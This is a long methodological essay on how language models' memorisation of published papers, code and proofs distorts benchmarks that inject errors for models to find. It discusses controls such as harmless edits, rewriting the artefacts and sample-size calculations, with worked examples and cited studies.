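For the third control, the builder has the tool that injects the errors make a harmless edit of about the same length as an error and in the same kind of place. In the first trial report, it could change "62.5% of patients recovered" to "five in eight patients recovered". If the model flags this edit, the content can't be the reason, because it is still correct.

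It is tempting to conclude that the model noticed a difference from the original it remembers. But a model that reacts to the tool's style would flag the edit too. The two explanations make different predictions for originals that the model has never seen, as these invented figures show:

| What the passage contains | Flagged in known originals | Flagged in unpublished originals |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5% | 5% |
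| A harmless edit, if only style matters | 15% | 15% |
| A harmless edit, if memory matters too | 25% | 15% |

The model can't remember an unpublished report, so style must account for the rise from 5% to 15% there. If the rate on known originals is also 15%, style explains that too, and the harmless edits give no evidence of memory. If the rate on known originals is 25%, the extra 10 points suggest that the model is comparing the text with the original from memory. A builder who tries harmless edits only on published papers would see 25% against 5% and couldn't tell how much of the difference came from style and how much from memory.

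Equal rates do not prove that memory played no part. A model may detect that "five in eight" has replaced "62.5%" but not flag the change because the two values are equal. The same model could still use its memory of the report to detect that 412 has been changed to 214.

It can also be hard to establish that an edit is harmless. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used similar edits, called placebo edits, in a study of what simple classifiers can detect in a language model's internal states. Two language models judged whether each edit was acceptable. One accepted 88–97% of the placebo edits. The other accepted only 44–72%, often rejecting edits on the grounds that a synonym had made the text less fluent or changed its meaning. The placebo edits were also smaller than the human rewrites in one of the datasets. If harmless edits are smaller than the injected changes, they will leave fewer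 traces of the tool, and the builder will underestimate the effect of style.

### A worked example of the effect on the score

Suppose a model finds 30% of the injected changes by reasoning, whether or not it remembers the original. It has some memory of half the originals, and in those, memory alone would reveal 20% of the changes. Suppose also that the two methods are independent, so the changes that memory reveals are as easy to find by reasoning as the rest.

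Memory adds a correct answer only when reasoning has failed (70% of items), the model knows the original (half of those) and memory reveals the change (20% of those). The score is therefore

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.37.

In symbols, with *c* for the success rate of reasoning, *m* for the share of originals that the model knows, and *q* for the share of changes in those that memory alone reveals, the score is

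*c* + (1 − *c*)*mq*.

This is the earlier formula, *mr* + (1 − *m*)*c*, with *r* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. In this example *r* is 0.44, so the model finds 44% of the changes in known originals and 30% of those in the others.

In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the model would find 150 changes in the 500 originals it doesn't know and 220 in the 500 it does. Of those 220, it would find 120 only by reasoning and 70 only by memory, and it could find the other 30 either way.

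Subtracting the result of a memory test from the score underestimates how well the model reasons, because the model could find some changes by either memory or reasoning. When it sees only the title and the altered sentence, the model finds the 100 changes that memory reveals, or 10% of all items. Reasoning would have found 30 of these anyway, so memory raised the score by only 7 points. The model would therefore score 30% by reasoning alone, but subtracting 10% from its score of 37% gives 27%.

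Independence is a convenient assumption, but probably not quite true. An unusual number in an abstract may be easier to remember, and easier to check because the paper repeats it elsewhere. The score stays at 30% if reasoning would find every change that can be found from memory, and rises by the full 10 points to 40% if reasoning would find none of them.

### How many items the comparison needs

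The builder in this example doesn't know that reasoning finds 30% of changes. To estimate it, the builder runs the model on a second set of items made from unpublished originals of the same difficulty. With 200 items in each set, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.092, or about 9 points.

A measured gap of 7 points would therefore have an interval from about −2 to +16, which is compatible with no effect and with one more than twice the true effect.

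Statisticians often plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed in each set is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.07² ≈ 710.

Xi and colleagues have 713 items in FLAWS, enough for only one of the two sets.

The comparison needs far fewer items if the builder first tests which originals the model has memorised. In the example, the model scores 44% on memorised originals and 30% on unpublished ones, a gap of 14 points instead of 7. Detecting this gap takes about 180 items per set. The saving depends on sorting the originals correctly. If the builder uses published work for the second set and doesn't detect that the model has memorised a fifth of it, the score on that set rises to about 33%, the gap shrinks to 11 points, and each set needs about 290 items.

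These figures all assume independent items, but a builder short of papers may put ten changes into each one. Results within a paper may then be correlated, because a model that knows the paper may find several of the changes, and clear writing makes all of a paper's errors easier to find. To compensate, the number of items must grow by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of changes per paper and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a paper. With ten changes and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the required number of items rises from 710 to about 1,350.

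In the astrophysics part of *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, whether a model found one error in a paper was almost independent of whether it found the others. The number of errors found per paper varied only 1.04 times as much as chance would predict. But those papers are newer than the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered them. Results could be correlated within papers that a model does remember.

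### When memory lowers the score

The calculation above lets memory only reveal changes. If the familiar version also hides a share *h* of the changes that reasoning would otherwise find, the success rate on known originals is

*r* = *c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Suppose that memory reveals none of the changes (*q* = 0) and hides a third of them. The model then finds 20% of the changes in known originals instead of 30%, and its score on the whole benchmark falls to 25%. Detecting the 5-point difference between this mixed set and the unpublished set takes about 1,250 items per set. If the first set contains only known originals, the difference is 10 points and about 290 items per set are enough.

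With *q* = 0.2, as in the first example, the two effects cancel when *h* is about 0.47, because the model gains 14 points on known originals and loses 14. The fourth control then shows no difference. Showing the model the title and the altered sentence could still reveal that it remembers many of the details.

A builder should therefore use a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. A score that is too low is also misleading, because it makes the model look worse at reviewing new work than it is. The sample sizes given here already allow for a two-sided test.

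### When the known originals are easier or harder

A comparison between known and unpublished originals measures memory only if a reviewer would do equally well on both by reasoning alone. Famous papers may be clearer than unpublished drafts, or they may contain harder arguments. Old code may have simpler bugs than new code, or harder ones because developers fixed the simple ones long ago. Unpublished drafts also tend to contain more errors of their own, which can distract a reviewer from the injected one.

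Any of these differences can imitate an effect of memory. If the model remembers nothing but the changes in famous papers are easier, so that reasoning finds 44% of them, the builder will see exactly the same 44% and 30% as in the worked example. A difference in difficulty can also mask a real effect. If reasoning finds only 12.5% of the changes in known originals, and memory reveals 20% as before, the model scores

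0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.30

on known originals. That equals its score on the unpublished set, and the effect of memory disappears from the comparison. More items won't help with either problem, because they only make the wrong answer more precise.

To reduce the problem, the builder can match the two sets on features that affect difficulty: the field, the length of the artefact, the type of change, and how many other passages contradict the change. The same tool should inject both sets of changes. The builder can also run a second model that finished training before any of the originals appeared. If that model also does better on the published set, the published set is probably easier. This check is imperfect because such a model will usually be older and weaker, and a change that is easy for a strong model may be hard for a weak one.

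If the sets already differ, the builder can adjust for the mix of items. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does this for injected citation errors, in which a paper misreports what another paper found. Three models without tools detected 16.7% of them in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. A reader who knows the field could reject some of these errors without opening the cited paper, such as a famous method attributed to the wrong source. This was true of 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

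To separate the two causes, the researchers recalculated the machine-learning result using the mix of errors from astrophysics. The detection rate fell from 47.4% to 39.6%, so the mix explained about 8 of the 31 points, or a quarter of the gap. They attribute the rest to the models' greater familiarity with the machine-learning literature. A separate system that always retrieved the cited papers improved only from 46.7% to 53.3%, which supports that interpretation.

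The adjustment does not remove every difference. Claude sorted the errors by type in a single pass, and a different model injected the errors in each field. The altered papers were also too new for the models to have seen, so the familiarity in question is with the cited papers, and a valid score should include that knowledge. The method would work equally well for comparing known originals with unpublished ones.

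### Evidence from code

Several coding benchmarks compare results on items a model probably knew with results on other items. The clearest signs of memorisation come from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models written specifications based on 186 public software projects. An agent had to build a complete program from each specification in an empty workspace with no network access. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked.

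To look for recalled code, Ding and colleagues divided each generated program into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and measured what share of them also occurred in the original project. GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 14.4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached 98.5% on one task. Three Claude models reproduced more than half of their code on at least 24 tasks each:

| Model | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap | Difference in success rate on tasks with over 50% overlap |
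|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

The last column compares these tasks with all the others. Ding and colleagues conclude that extensive overlap is far from a guarantee of success. They give no intervals for the differences, but the 95% margins are around 20 points either way by a rough calculation that treats each task as a single pass or fail. The data are therefore compatible with either a large benefit from memory or a disadvantage.

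The measure should also be read with caution because it divides the shared sequences by the length of the generated program, and the models generally wrote much less code than the original developers. A program can therefore consist almost entirely of recalled code and still lack half of the required functions. The tasks with high overlap may also differ in difficulty from the others, because the experiment did not control where a model reproduced the original. The same uncertainty applies to the BOBA-Bench results.

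Two security benchmarks compare older and newer items instead. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) asked models to decide whether Java code contained a security flaw. They counted a flaw as potentially memorised if its public record appeared before the model's training cutoff. The comparison uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

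| Model | F1 on all items | F1 on items after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Three of the four models scored higher after the older items were removed, although their scores should have fallen if memory had been raising them. (The accompanying text describes a rise for all four, but the reported figures for DeepSeek-v3 show a fall.) Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws may be harder, in which case their difficulty could be hiding an effect of memory.

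The samples were also small, with 200 pieces of code per model. Only about one in eight items in the full test set was older than GPT-4o's cutoff. If the sample had the same proportion, GPT-4o's rise came from removing about 25 items.

F1 also depends on how common flaws are in the sample. A hypothetical detector that finds half of all flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound code has an F1 of 0.48 if 15% of the code has a flaw and 0.53 if 20% does. That difference is about as large as GPT-4o's rise, even though the detector is the same. Reporting the share of flaws found and the share of sound code wrongly flagged separately would be a safer way to compare older with newer items.

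In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a smaller comparison, using 15 known vulnerabilities from before the models' cutoffs and 15 from after, all in C and C++ projects. Agents had to repair a vulnerability or write an input that triggers it.

| Task and model | Solved before the cutoff | Solved after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Repair, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
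| Triggering input, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Triggering input, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The results differ by at most one item (6.7 percentage points), and the researchers report no significant difference (*p* = 0.27). That was almost inevitable with groups this small, since the margin of error on GPT-4o's repair results is about 34 points. The test could have missed a large advantage for the models on the older vulnerabilities.

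Older items were not consistently easier in either security benchmark, but neither result shows that memory had no effect. Both results also rely on dates, which show only that a model could have seen an item. BenchChecker's comparison has the same problem with difficulty.

Most of this evidence concerns writing or repairing code. Memory could have a larger effect on benchmarks with injected changes, where remembering one number from the original can be enough to spot the change. JavaVulBench is the closest to this setting because models had to judge existing code, but its flaws occurred naturally, and a model may have seen both the flawed and corrected versions.

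### The experiment that combines the controls

Searches of arXiv found no experiment that gives models both injected errors and harmless edits, in both known and unknown originals, though one may have been published elsewhere. Studies that rewrite the code around a fault, such as *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025), instead vary how closely the code resembles the original.

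The nearest experiment, in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), used nearly 150 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing. A language model identified each paper's results, conclusions and main findings, then broke a link between them. In one paper, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the conclusion no longer followed. Each paper yielded up to three faulty versions, with the flaw in a result, a conclusion or a finding.

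Dycke and Gurevych also made versions that left the reasoning intact. They changed active sentences to passive, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or altered the spacing and moved tables. Automatic reviewers assessed the original and the edited versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared how many comments addressed the soundness of the research, how positive the reviews were and what scores they gave. The faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews.

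This design includes the second and third controls, but the harmless edits are not the same kind of change as the injected flaws. Moving a table leaves different traces from rewriting a conclusion, and the added language mistakes are themselves errors. The framework also doesn't separate papers a model was trained on from those it wasn't, although it can be applied to new papers. Two of the published examples alter papers from 2023 and 2024, which may be in some models' training data.

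Sorting these papers into known and unknown would reveal little if the reviews are the same with or without the flaws. An experiment on memory needs reviewers that find a fair share of the changes in unpublished work. It should score whether they locate each change, because a reviewer can notice one wrong number and still give the paper the same overall verdict.

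## Rewriting the artefact so that memory no longer matches it

Comparison from memory works because the altered artefact matches the original almost everywhere, so the injected change stands out. A benchmark builder can break that match by rewriting the whole artefact. They can rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, and use a test suite to check that the behaviour is the same. Papers and most proofs have no test suite, so their rewrites take more effort to check.

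### The method on a five-line program

The function below calculates the cost of an order. According to its description, orders of 100 items or more get a 10% discount, and delivery costs 8.

```python
def order_cost(items, price):
    goods = items * price
    delivery = 8
    discount = 0.1 if items >= 100 else 0
    return goods * (1 - discount) + delivery
```

The injected change replaces `>=` with `>` in the fourth line, so an order of exactly 100 items loses its discount. A model that has memorised the function can detect the missing `=` without reading the description.

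To rewrite the program, the builder can rename the variables, reorder the three middle lines (none depends on another) and restructure the condition so that it tests for small orders instead of large ones:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0 if a < 100 else 0.1
    d = 8
    e = a * b
    return e * (1 - c) + d
```

The same rewrite of the altered version differs only in its second line, which becomes `c = 0 if a <= 100 else 0.1`. With a price of 2 per item, the four versions give these results:

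| Version | 99 items | 100 items | 101 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206 | 188 | 189.8 |
| Original, rewritten | 206 | 188 | 189.8 |
| Altered | 206 | 208 | 189.8 |
| Altered, rewritten | 206 | 208 | 189.8 |

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, accept a rewritten pair only if it passes three checks:

1. The rewritten original passes all the tests.
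2. The rewritten altered version fails the same test as the altered version did before.
3. Undoing the injected change in the rewritten altered version makes it pass all the tests.

The third check confirms that the recorded line holds the fault and that the rewrite added no other fault that the tests can detect. If the tests covered 99 and 101 items but not 100, they would miss both the injected change and a careless rewrite that introduced the same mistake. Even renaming can break the code, because a call such as `order_cost(items=100, price=2)` elsewhere in the project fails if the builder renames the function and its parameters only where they are defined.

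A model that remembers what the program does, and not only its wording, can still find the fault after rewriting.

### Two studies with very different results

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, by Haroon, Khan and colleagues, first posted in April 2025 and since updated with newer models, tested whether ten models could still locate a fault after the program was rewritten. The researchers injected single-line faults, such as a swapped operator or a misplaced return statement, into 1,307 public Python and Java programs. They gave each model a faulty program with a description of what it should do, and asked for the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they rewrote the program and asked the same model again. In this experiment of 750,013 tasks, models failed after rewriting in 78% of the cases they had solved before.

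The rewrites added dead code (code that never runs or has no effect), misleading comments or misleading variable names, and in Java also changed the order of functions. The model under test wrote the dead code, comments and names. On average, the models found the fault again in 29% of cases with misleading names, 26% with misleading comments and 20% with dead code. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located the fault in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, but blamed a different line after the researchers renamed `board` to `final_result`, renamed a function and added a false comment.

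Daxerer and colleagues found in October 2026 that rewriting programs barely reduced how often models located the faults in them. They injected 610 one-line faults into 144 public solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and rewrote each faulty program in five ways. The models could not run any code. OpenAI's Luna 6 located 98.2% of the faults before rewriting and 96.7% after, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 went from 98.8% to 97.9%. OpenAI's Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9%.

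| Rewrite | What it does | Four-token sequences kept | Median change in length | Change in faults located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | Replaces variable names with single letters | 40% | None | −1.0 to +0.1 points for every model |
| State and literals | Rewrites constants and splits expressions | 49% | +71% | −1.0 to +0.1 points for every model |
| Distractors | Adds dead code, needless conditions and comments | 71% | +400% | −1.0 to +0.1 points for every model |
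| Control flow | Restructures loops, doubly negates conditions | 51% | +169% | Luna 6 −2.1 points, Qwen 3.8 −2.4 |
| Maximal mix | Combines 14 rewriting steps | 37% | +450% | Luna 6 −3.8 points, Qwen 3.8 −2.1 |

The losses came mainly from the two rewrites that contain double negations. In about 70% of their new errors on those rewrites, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The prompt told the models that the program contained one injected bug, and a double negation looks like one. If the models had depended on remembered wording, renaming should also have hurt them badly, since it left only 40% of the four-token sequences intact.

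Rewriting also complicates the answer key because it can split the faulty statement across several lines, as it did in 47% of the rewritten programs. Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines as correct. If they had accepted only the exact line, Luna 6 would have lost 8.8 points instead of 1.5. In an audit of 135 answers that named another line of the statement, 133 explained the fault correctly. A builder should therefore record the whole statement as the answer.

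### Explaining the contrast

| | Haroon and colleagues | Daxerer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 |
| Program length | 250 lines on average | Medians of 8 to 19 lines, by difficulty, before injection |
| Names after rewriting | Misleading | Single letters |
| Programs tested after rewriting | Only those the same model had solved | All |
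| Faults located before rewriting | 4–83%, by model and type of fault | 98.2–99.9% |

The 78% is partly a result of how the researchers selected the programs. Suppose a model locates each fault in 30% of attempts, purely by luck, and rewriting has no effect. If the researchers keep only the programs the model solved and test it on them again, it will fail on about 70% of them. Real models are more consistent than that, but the researchers would need to run them a second time on the unrewritten programs to measure how much more.

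Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, show how much the result can depend on whether we count only the problems a model had already solved. They renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and gave both versions to 18 models. The median model failed on 40% of the problems it had solved before renaming. Yet median accuracy over all problems fell by only 2.1 points for the strongest type of renaming, because the models also solved some problems they had failed before. For example, if a model solves 50 of 100 problems and then fails 20 of those after renaming, its score falls by only 2 if it also solves 18 that it had failed.

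Selection can't explain the whole contrast, because Daxerer and colleagues report a comparable figure for faults that Luna 6 had located both times before rewriting. Under the two most damaging rewrites, Luna 6 gave 91 wrong answers in about 2,400 runs on these faults, a failure rate of about 4%, compared with 78%.

Dead code doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. It was one of the most damaging rewrites in the earlier study but did little harm in the later one. That leaves the newer models, the shorter programs and the less misleading names, and we can't separate their effects using these two studies. Most of the LeetCode programs have less than a fifth as many lines as the average program in the earlier study.

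### Why neither result isolates memorisation

The original programs in both studies were public, so memory could have helped the models before rewriting. But a lower score after rewriting doesn't show that it did, because rewriting can make a program harder for any reader to understand. For example, a false comment would also mislead a programmer who had never seen the code.

A stable score doesn't rule out memory either. The LeetCode programs used familiar algorithms, and the models still received the original problem descriptions, which could help them recognise the problems. Daxerer and colleagues therefore interpret their results as sensitivity to the rewrites, not to unfamiliarity alone. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on text with the same meaning but different wording can raise scores.

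Memory can also add little to a score that is already close to 100%. Suppose a model remembers every original, and memory alone would reveal half of the changes. If reasoning finds 30% of the changes, memory raises the score by 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percentage points, but it adds only 1.5 points if reasoning finds 97%. An experiment on programs this easy could not distinguish a model that remembers all of them from one that remembers few.

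### SchrodingerRepo: rewriting old and new tasks

To find out whether rewriting removes an advantage of memory or just adds difficulty, a researcher can apply the same rewrite to tasks the model has never seen. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) did this for software repair.

The researchers first tested how much the models remembered about the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each bug description to the model piece by piece, without showing any code, and judged whether its answers contained specific details it had not yet been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

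Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, then rewrites each task at four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the description of the bug. A second language model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
- Level 2 renames the project's own files, classes and functions. For example, `QuerySet` in Django might become `LedgerSuite`. The real files keep their names, and a translator converts everything the agent reads and every command it sends.
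- Level 3 reorders functions and classes within a file, as far as their dependencies allow.
- Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form without fixing it.

After Levels 3 and 4, the researchers ran the project's tests. They kept a rewrite only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 tasks at each level.

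The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All four | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 42.3 | 14.4 |

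Gemini had the largest fall, 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Its result therefore isn't comparable with those of the other models, which were tested on the full set and fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 points.

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance and made the right code harder for the agents to find. With all four levels applied, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and DeepSeek 116% more, and over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

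Scores may have fallen because the rewrite removed details the model remembered, or because it made the tasks harder. Even to a programmer who has never used Django, the name `LedgerSuite` suggests less about what the code does than `QuerySet`. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the full rewrite on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after rewriting. If the rewrite simply made every task harder, the model's score on these tasks should have fallen too.

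This is the right comparison, but the evidence from it is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes. The same relative loss on the new tasks would be about 4 percentage points, or four to five tasks. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points on the difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size. The experiment also tested only one model, and the new tasks could come from older projects.

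The number of actions the agent took is a more sensitive measure. Rewriting increased it by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones. This supports the idea that the agent lost something it had known about the old projects. But the new tasks were also much harder for the agent, so the difference may have other causes.

The results may not transfer to finding injected changes. An agent repairing a bug first has to find the right file among hundreds, and familiar names help with that search, but a reviewer given a single function has no files to search.

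Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 144 questions about the code of three projects. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 after the code was rewritten, and DeepSeek's fell from 72.97 to 72.42. This task is closer to reviewing because it involves reading code without repairing it, although the questions didn't ask for errors.

Levels 3 and 4 changed only files or code that the human fix touched, which saved computing time. This would be risky in a benchmark with injected changes, because the style of a rewritten passage can stand out among untouched ones. The builder should therefore rewrite the whole artefact.

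### The same comparison for injected changes

The builder of an error-finding benchmark can test known and unpublished originals, each in the original wording and in a rewritten form. In the earlier worked example, a model finds 44% of the changes in known originals and 30% in unpublished ones. Suppose that rewriting removes all the benefit of memory and also makes the changes harder to find, so that reasoning alone finds 25%:

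| | Original wording | Rewritten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known originals | 44% | 25% | 19 points |
| Unpublished originals | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

The 14-point difference between the two falls is the effect of memory on known originals. The 19-point fall alone would have overstated this effect.

Unlike a direct comparison of known and unpublished originals, this design doesn't require the two sets to be equally difficult. It only requires that, apart from any effect on memory, rewriting lowers scores on both by the same number of points. If the model still remembers some of the content after rewriting, as it often will, the difference between the two drops underestimates the effect of memory.

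Comparing four groups requires a larger sample than the direct comparison of two. Detecting a 14-point difference with 80% power takes about 330 items per group if all the results are independent, compared with 180 per group for the direct comparison. Using the same items in both forms usually reduces the number needed.

### Papers: changing the facts as well as the wording

Rewording a paper doesn't change its numbers. If the builder only rephrases the first trial report, a model that has memorised the figure of 240 patients will still detect the change to 260. To prevent this, the builder has to change the facts consistently before injecting the error.

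For example, the builder can multiply every count by 4/3. The report then has 320 patients instead of 240, of whom 200 recovered, 88 did not and 32 left the study. The percentages are still 62.5%, 27.5% and 10%. The builder can then inject an error by changing 320 to 340. Remembering 240 no longer helps a model find the error, because every count differs from the published one.

Anything that depends on the counts has to change too. The 95% margin of error on the recovery rate, for instance, shrinks from 6.1 to 5.3 points. If the builder leaves 6.1 in the text, the report contains a second error that isn't in the answer key. The rewritten report describes a fictional trial, so the builder should label it as fictional in case someone takes it for a real one.

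Language models can do the rewording, but they make mistakes, such as changing "may reduce mortality" to "reduces mortality", which turns a cautious claim into an unsupported one. A model may also correct the injected error without mentioning it. Rewriting the correct version first and injecting the error afterwards is therefore safer.

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistakes occur in mathematics problems. Three earlier rewriting methods produced a correct reference answer for 87–95% of school-level problems and 80–87% of harder ones. If rewritten papers were equally unreliable, 5–20% of them would contain an unrecorded error before the builder injected any.

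RePro keeps a rewritten problem only if Lean, the proof checker, accepts a proof of its answer. This left 88% of the school-level problems and 59% of the harder ones. Lean cannot check that the formal statement means the same as the English text, so RePro uses a language model, which must judge them "consistent" three times in a row. Zhou and colleagues also had people check 2,400 rewritten problems from all the methods, and the human judgements agreed with the automatic ones.

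Some models did better on the rewritten problems, often because the new wording was clearer. Rewriting can therefore make a task easier as well as harder, and a gain from easier problems could hide a drop in score from models no longer being able to rely on memory.

### Proofs: what a checker can confirm

Renaming the variables is the safest rewrite for a proof. Hao and colleagues replace each name with one that the problem doesn't already use, so the mathematics stays the same. In one variant, they rename the variables *V*, *r* and *h* in a volume formula to "calendar", "monument" and "daybreak".

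Software can check rewrites of formal proofs. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks GPT to rename only the variables and hypotheses of a Lean theorem and list the old and new names. Lean ignores such names when it compares two statements, so it can verify that the original and renamed statements are equivalent. It can also check that the rewritten proof is valid and that the version with the injected error is not. The model being tested must not have access to Lean, because Lean would report where the altered proof fails.

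Hao and colleagues also tried deeper rewrites, which change the problem and its answer but keep the plan of the proof, so a remembered answer is less useful. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.3 points, but the new problems may simply have been harder.

Five copies of OpenAI's o3 model check each rewrite, and all five must approve it in two consecutive rounds. Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing. That figure assumes the judges make mistakes independently, which is unlikely for five copies of the same model. The manual audit, which covered 10% of the accepted problems and found no substantive errors, is better evidence.

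### Checks when there is no test suite

Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that rewrites whole research papers and tests whether models can still find an injected error. Related work covers shorter texts. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters did worse on school science questions when they were paraphrased, but the drop could reflect sensitivity to wording as well as memorisation.

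*TRACER* (2026) checked by hand whether rewriting preserved meaning. Two researchers independently compared 480 programming task descriptions with versions that language models had rewritten, measured how often they agreed, and then discussed the cases where they differed. They found that the vast majority of rewrites kept the meaning. Applying the same check to papers would require reviewers who know the field, because papers are longer and more technical.

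The injected change needs a separate check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, each edit must pass a mechanical validator and is retried if it fails. People can catch problems that software misses. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, a manual audit of 40 injected errors found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. The problems were concentrated in changes to numbers and empirical claims.

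A builder who rewrites a paper or an informal proof can combine these methods:

1. Rewrite the correct version, and have two experts compare it with the original independently, passage by passage.
2. Use software to list the numbers, units, signs, negations and cautious words such as "may" in both versions, and explain every difference.
3. Recalculate totals, percentages and margins of error, and check formal steps with a proof checker or algebra software where possible.
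4. Inject the change, then compare the two rewritten versions automatically. They should differ only in the recorded place.
5. Give the rewritten correct version to an expert who doesn't know whether it contains an error. Any genuine error the expert finds has to be corrected in both versions.
6. Test whether the model still recognises the work. If it can name the original paper or supply the published number of patients, the rewrite has not removed its memory of them, and the builder should check whether that knowledge still reveals the injected change.

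## Human reviewers who may have read the original

A benchmark with injected changes needs human reviewers for two jobs. Some take the test to provide a human baseline for judging the models, and others check that each injected change is an error. A reviewer who already knows the original can give a misleading result in either job.

In the trial report where the builder changed 412 patients to 214, a baseline reviewer who remembers 412 gets credit for finding an error that a reviewer who hasn't read the original can find only by checking. A reviewer validating the answer key may approve the change because it differs from the published number, without noticing that nothing else in the report contradicts 214. The item then enters the benchmark even though nobody could solve it from the text alone.

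A few exposed reviewers can noticeably raise a human baseline. Suppose reviewers find 30% of the changes by checking, but a fifth of them look up the original and find 90%. The baseline is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%. A model that finds 37% without having memorised the originals will seem worse than a human reviewer, although it is better at checking.

### How often reviewers recognise a published paper

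The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, each from a different widely read journal. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

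Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers (8%) noticed. Nine articles went on to a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of what they called serious methodological flaws.

The experiment was published with commentaries. One objection was that the referees may have been right to reject the articles, because accepting them the first time could have been the mistake. Other commentators found parts of the procedure unclear or questioned whether it was proper. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, was more sympathetic. He called Peters and Ceci "obviously ignorant" of his satirical formula for getting published, which was to avoid important problems, surprising results and clear writing.

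The rejections are also hard to interpret because there was no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their authors' real names. These journals rejected about 80% of what they received. If the resubmitted articles had the same chance of rejection as any other manuscript, the journals would have rejected at least eight of the nine about 44% of the time. The result suggests that acceptance depends partly on luck, but it can't show that the unknown institutions caused the rejections.

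The 8% is more useful to a benchmark builder than the rejections, but with only 38 people, its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 21%. It also counts only the people who recognised the article. Others may have read it and forgotten it, so nobody knows how many of the 38 had read it before.

The three detections stopped three of the 12 articles, so the rate per article was higher, at 25%. This is about what one would expect if roughly three people saw each article and each had an 8% chance of recognising it. If the same rate applies and reviewers don't confer, a builder who gives every item to three reviewers should expect at least one of them to recognise the original in about 22% of cases.

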